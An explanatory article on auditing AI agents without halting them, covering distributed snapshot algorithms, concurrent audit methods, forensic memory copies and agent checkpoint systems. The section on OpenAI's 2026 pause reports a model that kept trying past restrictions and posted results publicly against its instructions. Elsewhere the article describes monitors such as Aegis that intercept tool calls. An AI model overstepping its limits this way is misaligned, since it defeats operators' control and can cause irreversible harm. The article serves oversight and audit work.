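# Auditing AI Agents While They Keep Running

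## What is a live audit of an AI agent, and why not stop the agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay invoices and write code, and some agents work on a single task for hours or days. In a live audit, an auditor checks stated claims about an agent while it keeps working. The claim might be that a manager approved every large refund before the agent paid it, or that no payment is outstanding now. The system's contents change while the auditor is reading them.

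The problem is older than AI. Engineers who built databases and distributed systems (programs that run on several machines and communicate by sending messages) have worked on it since the 1970s, and so have accountants whose clients kept their books on computers that never shut down.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company has a refund agent, which pays customers back, and a purchasing agent, which pays suppliers. Both can draw on two company accounts, X and Y, and move money between them. The accounts start with £100 each and are stored in separate databases. Both agents make payments through an outside payment provider. Each agent has the parts below.

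| Part | What it does for the refund agent | State that an auditor may need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the case so far and writes the next step | Model version and settings |
| Harness (the software around the model) | Builds the model's input, executes its tool calls, keeps its memory | Current input text, unfinished calls, timers, retry counts |
| Memory | Keeps notes on earlier cases | Stored notes, including changes and deletions |
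| Tools | Look up balances, transfer money, send email | Databases and message queues behind the tools |
| Sub-agents | Check receipts on the refund agent's behalf | Their own input text and unfinished calls |
| Outside services | Pay the customer | The provider's records, which the company sees only in part |

The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, normally stay the same throughout a task. Most of what changes is therefore outside the model, in programs run by different teams and sometimes different companies. This makes it harder to establish both what happened and who is responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged procedure that the agent can load), a tool and a service. In one case, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which loads a third-party skill, which calls an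 outside service and receives sensitive data. An auditor can identify the caller from a log of the second agent's call, but not who started the task.

### Events, causes and global states

Suppose a customer is owed £120 and account X holds only £100. The refund then takes five steps:

1. The refund agent's model writes a tool call to move £30 from Y to X.
2. Y's database subtracts £30 and sends a transfer message to X's database.
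3. X's database receives the message and adds £30.
4. The refund agent instructs the provider to pay the customer £120 from X.
5. The provider pays.

An event is one step in one component. A message is anything that one component sends to another, such as the transfer notice, a tool's reply, or the text that the harness passes to the model. Messages take time to arrive, and that delay causes much of the trouble in live auditing.

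The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave the standard definition of causal order in 1978. Event A comes before event B if both happened in the same component and A happened first, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from A to B. Step 2 comes before step 3 because the transfer message links them. An earlier event in this order could have affected a later one, whether or not it did. If the purchasing agent opens a supplier's email at about the time of step 3, and no chain of messages joins the two events, they are concurrent. Timestamps can't reliably put them in order, because the clocks of two machines rarely agree exactly.

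A global state consists of the states of all components and the messages in transit between them. Between steps 2 and 3, account X holds £100, account Y holds £70, and a message transferring £30 is in transit. An auditor who leaves out the message will count only £170 and may report a loss that never occurred.

A transaction is a group of reads and writes meant to take effect together or not at all. Steps 2 and 3 should form one transaction, since a debit without the matching credit is an error. If the steps use two separate databases, whether they can guarantee this depends on the software that connects them. An irreversible action is one the operator cannot undo alone. The company can correct a mistaken transfer by sending £30 back from X to Y. After step 5, it can only ask for the £120 back, and it likewise cannot take back an email it has sent.

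### Audits, monitoring and tests before release

An audit starts with a claim and ends with a verdict on it. According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible verdict identifies the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. In their scheme, an action can be compliant, non-compliant, or undecidable from the record. For example, if the harness logs the amount and time of each refund but has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether a manager approved the large ones, however many entries it contains.

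An auditor's verdict can also depend on context. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, a retry with altered content, and a person's approval of the retry. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or tried to get around the check.

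Monitoring watches a process for signs of trouble so that somebody can step in. In *The CPAS/CCM experiences*, an account of early continuous auditing in large companies, Vasarhelyi (1996) wrote that monitoring requires constant measurement, standards for how the system should function, and the chance for management to intervene promptly and close to the event. He considered an audit a kind of after-the-fact monitoring that does not meet these requirements. But an audit gives assurance about a particular claim, which an absence of alarms does not.

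A monitor can nevertheless produce much of an auditor's evidence. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. It also wrote a signed record of every call, with the arguments, the output and the decision. The researchers built Aegis themselves and tested it on a small sample, so the results are better evidence that such records are feasible than that Aegis protects against attacks. The records also covered the immediate caller better than the delegation behind it.

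Testing before release has a different limit, because the actions in question have not happened yet. Inspecting the code can show that the email tool keeps no log, but not whether a manager approved last Tuesday's refund. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat this as indirect evidence about auditability, which seems right, since a security flaw in the code is different from a gap in the record.

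Their framework is mostly for an auditor who arrives the next day and asks what happened. A live audit also has to check claims about the present. "No refund is awaiting payment" is a claim about the global state, and a list of yesterday's tool calls can show whether it is true only if the list also includes every reply.

### What stopping the agent does

Stopping a system is the simplest way to inspect it, but doing so can leave work unfinished and block other programs. If the company halts both agents and the account software just after step 2, the £30 will have left Y and can't reach X until the halt ends. Databases also commonly lock a record while a transaction is changing it, so that no other program can interfere. If the program that began the transaction freezes, the lock can remain, and other programs that need the record must wait until they time out or the database cancels the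 transaction.

A halt between steps 4 and 5 can do more damage. The provider is a separate company, so it still pays the £120 and sends a confirmation, which the halted harness doesn't receive. When the harness restarts, the request has timed out, so the harness may treat it as failed and send it again. Unless the provider recognises the duplicate, it will process a second request for £120 against an account that now holds £10. Meanwhile, customers have kept writing, a supplier's quotation has lapsed and some login credentials have expired, so the agents resume with outdated notes.

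A gentler way to stop is to refuse new work and let the agents finish what they have begun. This avoids most half-done transfers, but it gives a misbehaving agent more time to act and removes the unfinished operations that the auditor may have come to inspect. An agent several days into one task may also have no convenient stopping point.

Halting the agent also doesn't produce a full global state. The command reaches different machines at different moments and never reaches the provider. The company gets only a static copy of its own components and whatever message queues it can read.

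Stopping the agent is enough for many purposes, and sometimes it is plainly right. If an agent is sending money to the wrong people, stopping it is worth leaving a few transfers stuck. A stopped component is also far easier to examine, because the auditor can copy databases and memory files in any order without new writes destroying the evidence. The operator can also stop only part of the agent. For example, withdrawing the payment tool while the agent continues to answer questions removes the most expensive risk and leaves most of the service running.

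### OpenAI's pause of 2026

OpenAI halted one of its own models in 2026 and later restored access to it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, a general-purpose system designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had put into limited, monitored internal use. Unlike earlier models, which gave up when they met a restriction, it often kept trying, and in several cases it acted outside its limits. The existing controls judged each action separately, but some of the unwanted outcomes came from sequences of actions that could each look acceptable.

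In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but it published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the post. Other participants in the public contest had already read it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by another developer's model. Stopping the model would have prevented further posts but could not have undone this one.

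OpenAI paused internal access and used the failures to write new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Limited access had resumed several weeks before the July publication. Pausing individual sessions instead of the whole deployment still interrupts some work unnecessarily. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has been tuning it since to reduce these interruptions.

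The evidence that this worked is encouraging but thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gave no rate, and it judged all the misses to be low severity. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the replays may not produce the same misbehaviour each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. It also observed no serious circumvention after access resumed, but this is its own report on a few weeks of limited use.

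The pause probably caused little disruption, since the users were inside OpenAI and no customer was waiting for a refund. Pausing would be more disruptive for a company whose agents handle all its payments, so that company has more reason to learn what it can while they run.

### How accountants audited live systems

Once their clients' computers ran around the clock, financial auditors also had to choose between stopping a system to audit it and auditing it while it ran. *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security* (Ruthberg and McKenzie, 1977), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, already listed interactive audit tools separately from tools for use after processing. Methods for examining a system during its normal work became known as concurrent audit techniques.

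Lainhart and Snyder, two auditors at the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, compared the options in the 1970s. Their paper, *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, explained that the cheapest was to reconcile the documents that went into the computer with the reports that came out. This could show an auditor that a record had gone missing, but not where. The next option was to process invented transactions in a separate run. This tested the programs well, but it took up machine time that a round-the-clock system could hardly spare. It also made the system look better than it did in normal use, because traffic was lighter than usual and the operators took special care over the auditor's run.

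The most thorough option was the integrated test facility, in which the auditor's test transactions enter the system among the live ones. To test the refund agent this way, the auditor would invent a customer with a complaint, but the agent may send that customer real money. Lainhart and Snyder noted that payment systems need "blockages" to stop the test payments, and that adding these to a finished system could mean redesigning nearly all of it. Their own compromise let test and live transactions enter together, split them so that the same programs processed them on separate data, and merged them again for the reply.

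Other techniques followed real transactions. In the snapshot technique, auditors tagged selected transactions, and the software recorded them before and after each stage of processing. The accounting term is narrower than the one in distributed systems, where a snapshot records the state of the whole system. Embedded audit modules went further by collecting evidence continuously. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018, reprinted from 1989) describes them as sections of code inside an application that capture information significant to an audit.

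Code of that kind can slow the system it observes. Vasarhelyi, who had published a method of continuous auditing with F. B. Halper in 1991, therefore worked in two phases. In the first, the auditors copied reports the system already produced and analysed them on a separate workstation. In the second, they placed probes inside the system, preferably when its owners were replacing major software anyway. He also suggested a middle course of reading the traces that databases keep for backup and recovery. With these methods, auditors could run tests every day that they used to run once a year.

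Many of Vasarhelyi's tests were equations between quantities at different points in a process. In a billing system, for example, the amount billed should equal the amount received for billing, less the items that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the items held back. The refund and purchasing agents have an equation of the same sort, as long as no new money comes in:

balance of X + balance of Y + transfers in transit + payments made = £200

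The check works only if all four figures belong to the same global state. A program that copies Y's balance before step 2 and X's balance after step 3 counts the £30 twice and gets a total of £230. Freezing the accounts would prevent this error. In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a way to prevent it while the system keeps running.

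## How can the state of a running system be recorded without stopping it?

A program that reads the parts of a working system one after another can report a total that was never true. Suppose accounts X and Y hold £100 each, and X sends £30 to Y. No other money moves, and an auditor's program reads each balance once.

| Order of reading | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X before the transfer, then Y after the money arrives | £100 | £130 | £230 |
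| Y before the money arrives, then X after the money leaves | £70 | £100 | £170 |

These are the double count and the missed message from the earlier transfer. The two balances in the £170 reading existed at the same time, but those in the £230 reading never could have. In a busy system, two such errors can cancel out. If the program counts one £30 transfer twice and misses another in transit, it reports the correct total of £200 despite both errors.

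A cut divides a system's events into those a recording includes and those it leaves out. The cut is consistent if, whenever it includes an event, it also includes all the events that caused that event. The £230 reading includes the arrival of the money but not its departure, so its cut is inconsistent. The cut behind the £170 reading is consistent, but the reading leaves out the message carrying the money. *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008) gives two conditions that a recorded global state must meet. If the sender's recorded state includes the sending of a message, the message must appear either in the receiver's state or in transit, but not in both. If the sender's state does not include the sending, the message must appear in neither place.

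### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to record the state of a running system whose components don't share an exact clock. If they did share one, each component could record its state at an agreed time.

In their model, processes (here, the two account databases) send messages along one-way channels. A process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. Let *n* be the number of messages X has sent to Y when X records its state, and *m* the number Y has received from X when Y records its own. The two records are consistent only if *n* ≥ *m*, in which case messages *m* + 1 to *n* are in transit. In the £230 reading, *n* is 0 and *m* is 1, so the records are inconsistent.

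Y has no way of observing *n* directly. X therefore sends a marker, an extra message with no effect on the accounts, immediately after message *n*. Messages ahead of the marker belong to the snapshot, and messages behind it do not. The whole algorithm consists of two rules:

- Marker-sending rule: when a process has recorded its own state, it sends one marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else along that channel.
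- Marker-receiving rule: when a marker arrives and the process has not yet recorded its state, it does so before it receives anything more along that channel, and records the channel as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records the channel as the messages that arrived along it after that recording and before the marker.

Any process can start a snapshot by recording its state and following the sending rule. In the example, Y starts one while the £30 is on its way:

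1. X subtracts £30, which leaves £70, and sends the transfer to Y.
2. Before the transfer arrives, Y records its balance of £100, sends a marker to X, and begins to list whatever comes from X.
3. The transfer arrives. Y adds the £30 as usual, which brings its live balance to £130, and puts the transfer on its list.
4. Y's marker reaches X. X records its balance of £70, records the channel from Y as empty, and sends a marker to Y.
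5. X's marker reaches Y, and Y closes the list, which contains one transfer of £30.

The snapshot records £70 at X, £100 at Y and £30 in transit from X to Y, which adds up to £200. Neither database stopped work, and the £30 arrived well before the snapshot was complete.

Starting the recording differently would change the figures but not the total. If X starts recording before it sends the money, it records £100, and its marker travels ahead of the transfer, so Y also records £100. If X starts just after sending the money, it records £70, and its marker travels behind the transfer, so Y records £130 and an empty channel.

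The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel. Each process must then send its records to whoever is assembling the result. The overhead is moderate. According to Kshemkalyani and Singhal, the number of messages grows with the number of channels, and the time grows with the number of steps between the processes furthest apart. Two accounts need two markers, while fifty agents that can all message one another need 2,450, one for each one-way channel.

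### A recorded state that never occurred

The state in the example did exist, between steps 1 and 3. But the algorithm can also record a state that the system never passed through. Suppose that both accounts hold £100, and that X starts a snapshot by recording its balance and sending a marker to Y. While the marker is on its way, three things happen:

1. X sends £30 to Y.
2. Y sends £20 to X.
3. X receives the £20.

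The marker now reaches Y, ahead of the £30. Y records its balance of £80 and sends a marker back, and X records the £20 as in transit. The snapshot is £100 at X, £80 at Y and £20 on its way to X. The total is right, but X had already sent its £30 when Y's balance fell to £80, so X never held £100 while Y held £80.

Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could nevertheless have passed through such a state on its way from its state when recording began to its state when recording ended. In the example, this would have happened if Y had sent its £20 slightly before X sent its £30. After Y's payment, X would have held £100 and Y £80, with £20 in transit, as recorded. The £30 would then have left X, the £20 would have arrived, and the final state would have been the same.

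The general proof repeats this swap. Call an event early if it happened before its own process recorded its state, and late if it happened afterwards. Suppose a late event comes immediately before an early one in the actual sequence. The two must belong to different processes, because every event in a process after it records its state is late. The early event also cannot be the receipt of a message sent in the late event. If it were, the sender would have sent a marker before the message, the marker would have arrived first, and the receiver would have recorded its state before receiving the message, making the receipt a late event too.

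Neither event affects the other, so swapping them gives another sequence that the system could have followed, with the same state after both. Enough swaps bring all the early events to the front. The snapshot is the system's state at the boundary between early and late events, where each process is in the state it recorded and each channel holds the messages that its sender sent early and its receiver had not yet received. The swaps move only events between the start and the end of recording, so the states at both ends stay the same.

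An auditor with such a snapshot can say that the system could have been in this state at some point during the recording, but not that it was. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) points out that no protocol can guarantee that the recorded state occurred if the system is asynchronous, meaning that its processes share no clock and messages can take any length of time. This uncertainty is harmless for some claims, notably those about stable properties, which remain true once they become true.

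### What the algorithm assumes

The proof assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent, so the marker arrives before anything sent after it. Suppose that X records £100, sends its marker and then sends the £30, but the transfer overtakes the marker. Y adds the money, receives the marker, and records £130. The auditor again gets a total of £230, which counts the £30 twice, even though X and Y both followed the snapshot algorithm.

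The channels must also deliver every message, since a single lost marker leaves the snapshot incomplete. Virginia Tech's *Global State Recording*, a set of course slides, adds that channels must not duplicate messages. Every process has to cooperate and keep running. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) emphasises that each process must also record its own state in a single step. A database that keeps accepting writes while a program copies it table by table does not meet that condition, so inconsistent readings can recur inside one component.

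These assumptions can fail even on machines that one company controls. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the algorithm's guarantee does not carry over to the processor clusters companies use to train AI models, because messages can arrive out of order and components can crash. The paper covers training, not deployed agents, but agents also depend on queues and machines that can fail.

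Snapshots don't require ordered channels if every message carries a counter value. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes snapshots based on logical clocks, which are counters that each process increases with every event and attaches to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the number on the message. To take a snapshot, the processes agree on a number, and each records its state as its counter passes that number. A message sent after the sender's recording has a higher number, so the receiver can record its own state before processing the message, even if other messages are late. The processes must also keep logs to establish which messages were in transit, unless they send further markers through the channels. If they treat the snapshot request as a message with a very large number, the method is equivalent to Chandy and Lamport's.

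### What fails with AI agents

A company could add markers to the queues between its own agents and databases. It would have to change each harness to record its state and forward the markers before executing another tool call. But the refund agent also uses a payment provider, whose software can't process markers. The snapshot can show that the harness has requested a £120 payment and received no reply, but not whether the request is still on its way, the provider is working on it, or the payment has gone through and only the confirmation is missing.

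The provider can also make the record of the company's own components inconsistent. Suppose the refund agent's harness records its state, sends a marker to the accounts database and then asks the provider to pay a customer. The provider pays and notifies the database directly. If that notice arrives before the harness's marker, the database's recorded state will include a payment that the harness's recorded state does not show as requested. The cut is then inconsistent even though every company component followed the rules, because the notice came through a service that the rules do not cover.

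Payment companies usually send such notices as webhooks, which are messages to a web address that the customer has set up. The payment company Wise warns customers in *Event ordering* that webhooks may arrive out of chronological order. It attaches increasing sequence numbers to some types of event so that the receiver can sort them, but the numbers can have gaps, so a missing number does not prove that a message is missing. Checkout.com, which processes card payments, tells customers on its help page *Are webhooks delivered in chronological order?* that they are not, and refers them to the time field in each message.

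Some services guarantee even less. Fourthwall's *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices* explains that notice of a change to an order may arrive before notice that the order exists, and that the same notice may arrive twice or not at all. The platform advises customers who need consistent data to fetch it periodically and compare it with their own. This works well for bookkeeping and will often settle whether a payment went through, but each fetch is a separate reading and has the same timing problem as any other.

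Model calls are difficult to record for a different reason. While the model is writing a reply, its unfinished work is on the machines that run the model, often at another company, and the harness has only the request until the response arrives. SymTrace, the debugging system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), uses hooks in the agent software to save each request with its response, without changing the agents' logic or the order in which they run. This records completed calls well, but captures none of the model's state partway through a call.

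For most audits, it is best to treat an unfinished model call as a message in transit. The snapshot then contains the exact text the harness sent and a note that no reply has arrived. If the model only returns text, the snapshot misses no actions, because the harness cannot act on a reply it has not received. The reply itself remains unknown, and sending the same request again may produce a different one. If the model's provider runs its own tools during the call, such as a web search, they may also have had effects that the provider has not yet reported to the harness.

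Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, avoid some of these difficulties by saving the state of an agent's environment only between tool calls, when no command is halfway through changing a file. They warn that if a program captures local and remote state independently, the result may describe an environment that never existed, which is the £230 problem again. Waiting for a gap between calls suits an operator who wants to return the agent to an earlier state, but it suits an auditor less well if they need to inspect a tool call in progress.

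### Biswas's proposal for agents

*Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Debmalya Biswas of the IT services company Wipro, proposes using snapshots to monitor agents. It considers a parent agent that divides a task among other agents, which may divide it further. Biswas says these agents are hard to monitor because nobody can observe the whole system, messages take time to arrive, and the parent may choose its helpers only as the work proceeds. Chandy and Lamport, by contrast, assumed a fixed set of processes.

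Biswas distinguishes four kinds of question that an operator might ask:

| Kind of query | Example | Can a snapshot answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | What is agent A doing now? | The operator can ask A's provider directly |
| Composite | Have A, B and C reached states *x*, *y* and *z*? | Yes, if the answer stays true once it is true |
| Historical | How many times have A and B been suspended? | Yes, as of a time in the past |
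| Relationship | What was A's state when B was in state *y*? | Only if a snapshot happened to catch B in state *y* |

Each agent in his design has a log manager, which records every message and every change in the agent's status, such as from executing to suspended or cancelled. If the clocks are synchronised, a snapshot at time *t* consists of all relevant agents' logs up to *t*. The operator finds the relevant agents by starting with the parent's log, looking up the agents it called, and doing the same for each of those.

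Biswas promises in the abstract to show how a "snapshot based algorithm" can answer such queries, but presents only a design and reports no implementation, experiment or measurement. The method uses no markers and relies on a common clock, which Chandy and Lamport did without. This makes it far easier to add to existing agents, since logs with timestamps are common and no outside service has to forward anything.

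To allow for clocks that disagree, Biswas suggests reading the parent's log up to *t* and the helpers' logs up to *t* plus the skew, the difference between the clocks. This works if the operator knows the exact skew. If the operator knows only an upper limit, a helper's log may run past the parent's and include an instruction that the parent's log does not yet show as sent. Because the logs list messages, an auditor could find the first message that a helper's log shows as received but no log shows as sent, and cut the helper's log off just before it. Repeating this for every agent would produce a consistent cut if the logs are complete.

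### Copies of live storage in digital forensics

Police investigators and security teams have to copy the memory of computers that they cannot always switch off. Copying takes time, and other programs keep changing the memory during the process. The copy may then contain an index from one moment and the contents it refers to from another, which can lead an analyst to attribute data to the wrong program. Specialists call this page smearing, and it is common on heavily used machines.

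*Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling, 2025) sets out measures for the quality of copies made while a system is running. Atomicity describes how free a copy is from signs that other programs were active during the copying. Integrity describes how well the copy preserves the contents of memory as they were at a chosen starting time.

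| Measure | What the copy must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Causal consistency (atomicity) | For every change it includes, it also includes the changes that caused it |
| Quasi-instantaneous consistency (atomicity) | All its values were in memory together at some moment during the copying |
| Instantaneous consistency (atomicity) | The program copied every part of memory at the same moment |
| Permissive integrity | Every value is the one that memory held at the starting time |
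| Restrictive integrity | No part of memory changed between the starting time and the copying of that part |

Suppose one server holds the balances of accounts X and Y in memory, each at £100, and copying starts at 12:00. X pays out £30 at 12:01, and Y makes an unrelated payment of £20 at 12:02. If the program copies X at 12:00 and Y at 12:03, it gets £100 and £80. Neither payment caused the other, so the copy is causally consistent, but the server never held those two values together. If the program copies both balances at 12:03, it gets £70 and £80. The server did hold these values together, so the copy is quasi-instantaneous, but it lacks integrity with respect to 12:00.

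Copy-on-write satisfies both measures without freezing the server. At 12:00 the copying software blocks all changes to memory. When a program tries to change a part not yet copied, the software saves the old contents before allowing the change. The finished copy shows £100 and £100, as at 12:00, and each program has waited only while the software saved the contents that the program was about to change. Ottmann and colleagues suggest doing this from a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, so that the copying interferes less with the operating system under examination.

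Chandy and Lamport's algorithm guarantees only causal consistency, the weakest of these forms of atomicity. On a single computer, an investigator can ask for a stronger form because there is only one clock. So if the harness runs in a virtual machine that the company controls, an auditor can get a better record of the harness than of the system as a whole. This method does not cover databases on other machines or the payment provider.

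A copy can meet the stronger-sounding measure without meeting the weaker one. Suppose that X and Y each hold £100, and that X sends £30 to Y and then receives £30 from a customer. A program that copies X before the transfer and Y after it records £100 and £130. If the customer pays before copying ends, the server does hold those two balances at the same time, so the copy is quasi-instantaneous. But it includes the transfer's arrival at Y and not its departure from X. Ottmann and colleagues show that a quasi-instantaneous copy cannot have this fault if every change writes a value that has never been there before. An auditor who copies each balance with a version number that rises at every change can therefore tell whether X's £100 was copied before the transfer or after the customer paid.

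Ottmann and colleagues also note that most common programs for copying memory don't guarantee even causal consistency. They know of no research on how often the resulting errors make a copy appear to contain incriminating evidence that was never in memory. An auditor who uses an ordinary memory copy to accuse an agent or its operator should therefore look for confirmation in another record.

### Two auditors with different snapshots

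Two auditors can take consistent snapshots of the same system and still disagree about which events had happened. Suppose that X and Y each hold £100 in separate databases, and that one auditor starts a snapshot at X at almost the same moment as a second auditor starts one at Y. Each auditor's markers carry a label so that the databases can keep the two snapshots apart. X records £100 for the first auditor and then pays a supplier £30. Y records £100 for the second auditor and then pays a customer £20. When the markers from each database reach the other, Y records £80 for the first auditor and X records £70 for the second. The first snapshot therefore includes only the payment to the customer, and the second includes only the payment to the supplier.

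The first auditor's snapshot contains Y's payment but not X's, and the second's contains X's but not Y's. Both snapshots are consistent, since neither payment caused the other, but if the auditors compare them, they may suspect that somebody has altered a record.

Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, explains when a system can rule this out. He generalises the CALM theorem, which is about the tasks that the parts of a distributed system can do without coordinating. He compares global snapshots, which only have to be consistent cuts, with atomic snapshots, where a single ordering of all the payments and snapshots must account for every answer.

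His proof needs only two participants. X makes its payment and then answers a request for a snapshot, and Y does the same, with no messages between them. X's answer includes only X's payment, and Y's includes only Y's. Both answers are acceptable as global snapshots. To be atomic snapshots, they would have to fit a single sequence of X's payment, X's answer, Y's payment, Y's answer, and then X's payment again, which is impossible because X's payment happens only once.

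Each participant can therefore answer requests for global snapshots on its own, even while a network failure separates it from the other. Atomic snapshots need coordination, for instance through a single service that puts all payments and snapshot requests in order. During a network failure, a database that cannot reach that service must either wait or risk giving an answer that conflicts with the other database's, so that no single order of events fits both. For a company whose agents make payments all day, waiting causes some of the same disruption as stopping them.

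A single auditor can avoid the disagreement with less overhead by starting each snapshot only after the previous one is complete. Every component then records a later state than before, so each new snapshot includes all the events in the previous one. Two independent auditors can agree to take turns, or one can use the other's snapshot.

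## How much of an agent's state do today's checkpoints capture?

The software around an agent often saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state that let it restart after a crash or a mistake. An auditor can read them without adding markers to any queue. But developers choose what to save so that the agent can restart, and it can often do so from much less than its full state.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve checkpointing systems and found three kinds. Some save only the framework's record of the work (the framework is the software library used to build the agent). Others save the files in the agent's working folder. The most thorough save the whole sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs programs), including those programs' memory. The table covers the five systems they studied in detail.

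| System | What it saves | When | What it leaves out | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | Messages, intermediate results, the operations due next | After every step | Files and running programs | Saves between steps |
| CrewAI (framework) | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory | By default, when a task is complete | Files and running programs | Saves between tasks |
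| Hermes (general-purpose agent) | Files in the project folder | Before the agent edits files or runs a command that Hermes recognises as destructive | Running programs, most of the conversation, files over 10 MB | The edit waits for the copy |
| Cline (coding agent) | All files in the project folder, linked to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs, files elsewhere | Copies after the tool has finished |
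| E2B (cloud sandboxes) | All files and memory in the sandbox | When the developer's code asks | Anything outside the sandbox, including framework records stored elsewhere | Pauses the whole sandbox briefly |

The latest checkpoint can be much older than the agent's current state. If one LangGraph step looks up a customer, writes a file and sends an email, the checkpoint includes none of this until the step ends. By default, CrewAI saves nothing until a task is complete, which may take many model calls, although developers can make it save after each call. Hermes makes at most one copy of a folder per conversation turn. If the agent rewrites a file five times in one turn, the checkpoint contains the version from before the first edit.

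Hermes and Cline both copy files with Git, a program for storing successive versions of code. Git doesn't pause other programs while it copies, so even a copy of one folder may mix files from different moments. Copies of a running computer's memory have the same problem.

E2B avoids this by pausing everything in the sandbox. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 1.07 seconds per checkpoint on their own installation of E2B, and they cite the company's figure of roughly 4 seconds per gigabyte of memory. Whether such a pause counts as halting the agent is a matter of degree. A coding agent that already waits several seconds for each reply from its model will barely be slowed by a one-second pause. A customer-service agent that pauses after every tool call will be noticeably slower, and it can't respond to messages that arrive during a pause.

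Some checkpoints also depend on the agent's own code. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can save a test every three turns and resume it after a crash, but only if the agent supports checkpointing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns in the documentation for its Hawk software that an agent that never calls the checkpointing code will produce no checkpoints, even when the operator has switched checkpointing on. An auditor should confirm that the checkpoints exist before relying on them.

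### Parts from different moments

Wu, Li and colleagues use a model derived from Chandy and Lamport's to describe what an operator gets back from a partial checkpoint. A system consists of parts that change independently, such as the main agent, a sub-agent, the conversation record and the working folder. A checkpoint covers some set of these parts, *K*. When the operator restores it at time *t*, the agent resumes from this configuration:

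(saved states of the parts in *K*, recovered states of the other parts, outside world at time *t*)

After a restore, a part outside *K* may be newer than the checkpoint because it kept running, or older because it restarted from its original files. The outside world does not return to its earlier state.

Suppose the framework saves the refund agent's conversation at 10:00, before the agent has asked a manager to approve a £120 refund. At 10:10 the manager approves it and the agent stores the approval in a file. At 10:20 the provider pays the refund. The agent then crashes, and at 10:30 the operator restores the framework's checkpoint. The conversation is now from 10:00, the file from 10:10 and the provider's records from 10:30. Each part is accurate, but together they show a state the system was never in before the restore, in which the refund has been approved and paid but the agent has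 not yet asked for approval.

The same mixture can arise without a restore. If an auditor opens the 10:00 checkpoint at 10:30 and compares it with the live files and the provider's records, the data comes from the same three moments. To interpret it correctly, the auditor needs to know when the software saved each part.

The model also differs from Chandy and Lamport's in having no separate record of messages in transit. It includes a message only if one of the parts has saved it as pending work. This matches how agent systems save their state, but a checkpoint may therefore omit a payment request that has left the harness and not yet reached the provider.

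Wu, Li and colleagues identify five ways in which a restored system can go wrong even though every saved part is a faithful copy:

- Incomplete internal state: the checkpoint omits something inside the system that later work depends on. The framework may record that a configuration file passed its checks, while the file itself comes back from an original template that nobody checked.
- Inconsistent checkpoint: the saved parts include an effect without its cause, so they do not form a consistent cut. The conversation may report that the tests passed, while the files date from before the repair that made them pass.
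- External mismatch: the outside world has changed since the checkpoint. A saved list of current employees may include somebody who has since left.
- Nondeterministic replay: the agent repeats a step from the same state and gets a different result. A test that samples cases at random may find a defect the first time and miss it the second.
- Unrecorded external effect: an outside service has acted, but the restored state predates the record of it. A login credential that the agent requested may remain active with nobody keeping track of it.

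The replay and unrecorded-effect problems arise when somebody restarts the agent, which may then pay the same refund twice. They matter less to an auditor who only reads a checkpoint, but missing or inconsistent parts and changes outside the system can still mislead that auditor.

### How often the parts disagree

Wu, Li and colleagues measured how common these failures are by running 347 tasks on each of the five systems, for 1,735 runs in all. Of the tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs such as configuring a server. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved shell commands, databases and a simulated household. For each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint using the system's own recovery mechanism. Language-model agents then searched the records for possible failures and tested them on the restored system. Manual inspection suggested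 that 98.7% of the failures the agents reported were real and that the agents missed almost none.

| Runs with each failure, out of 347 | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| External mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
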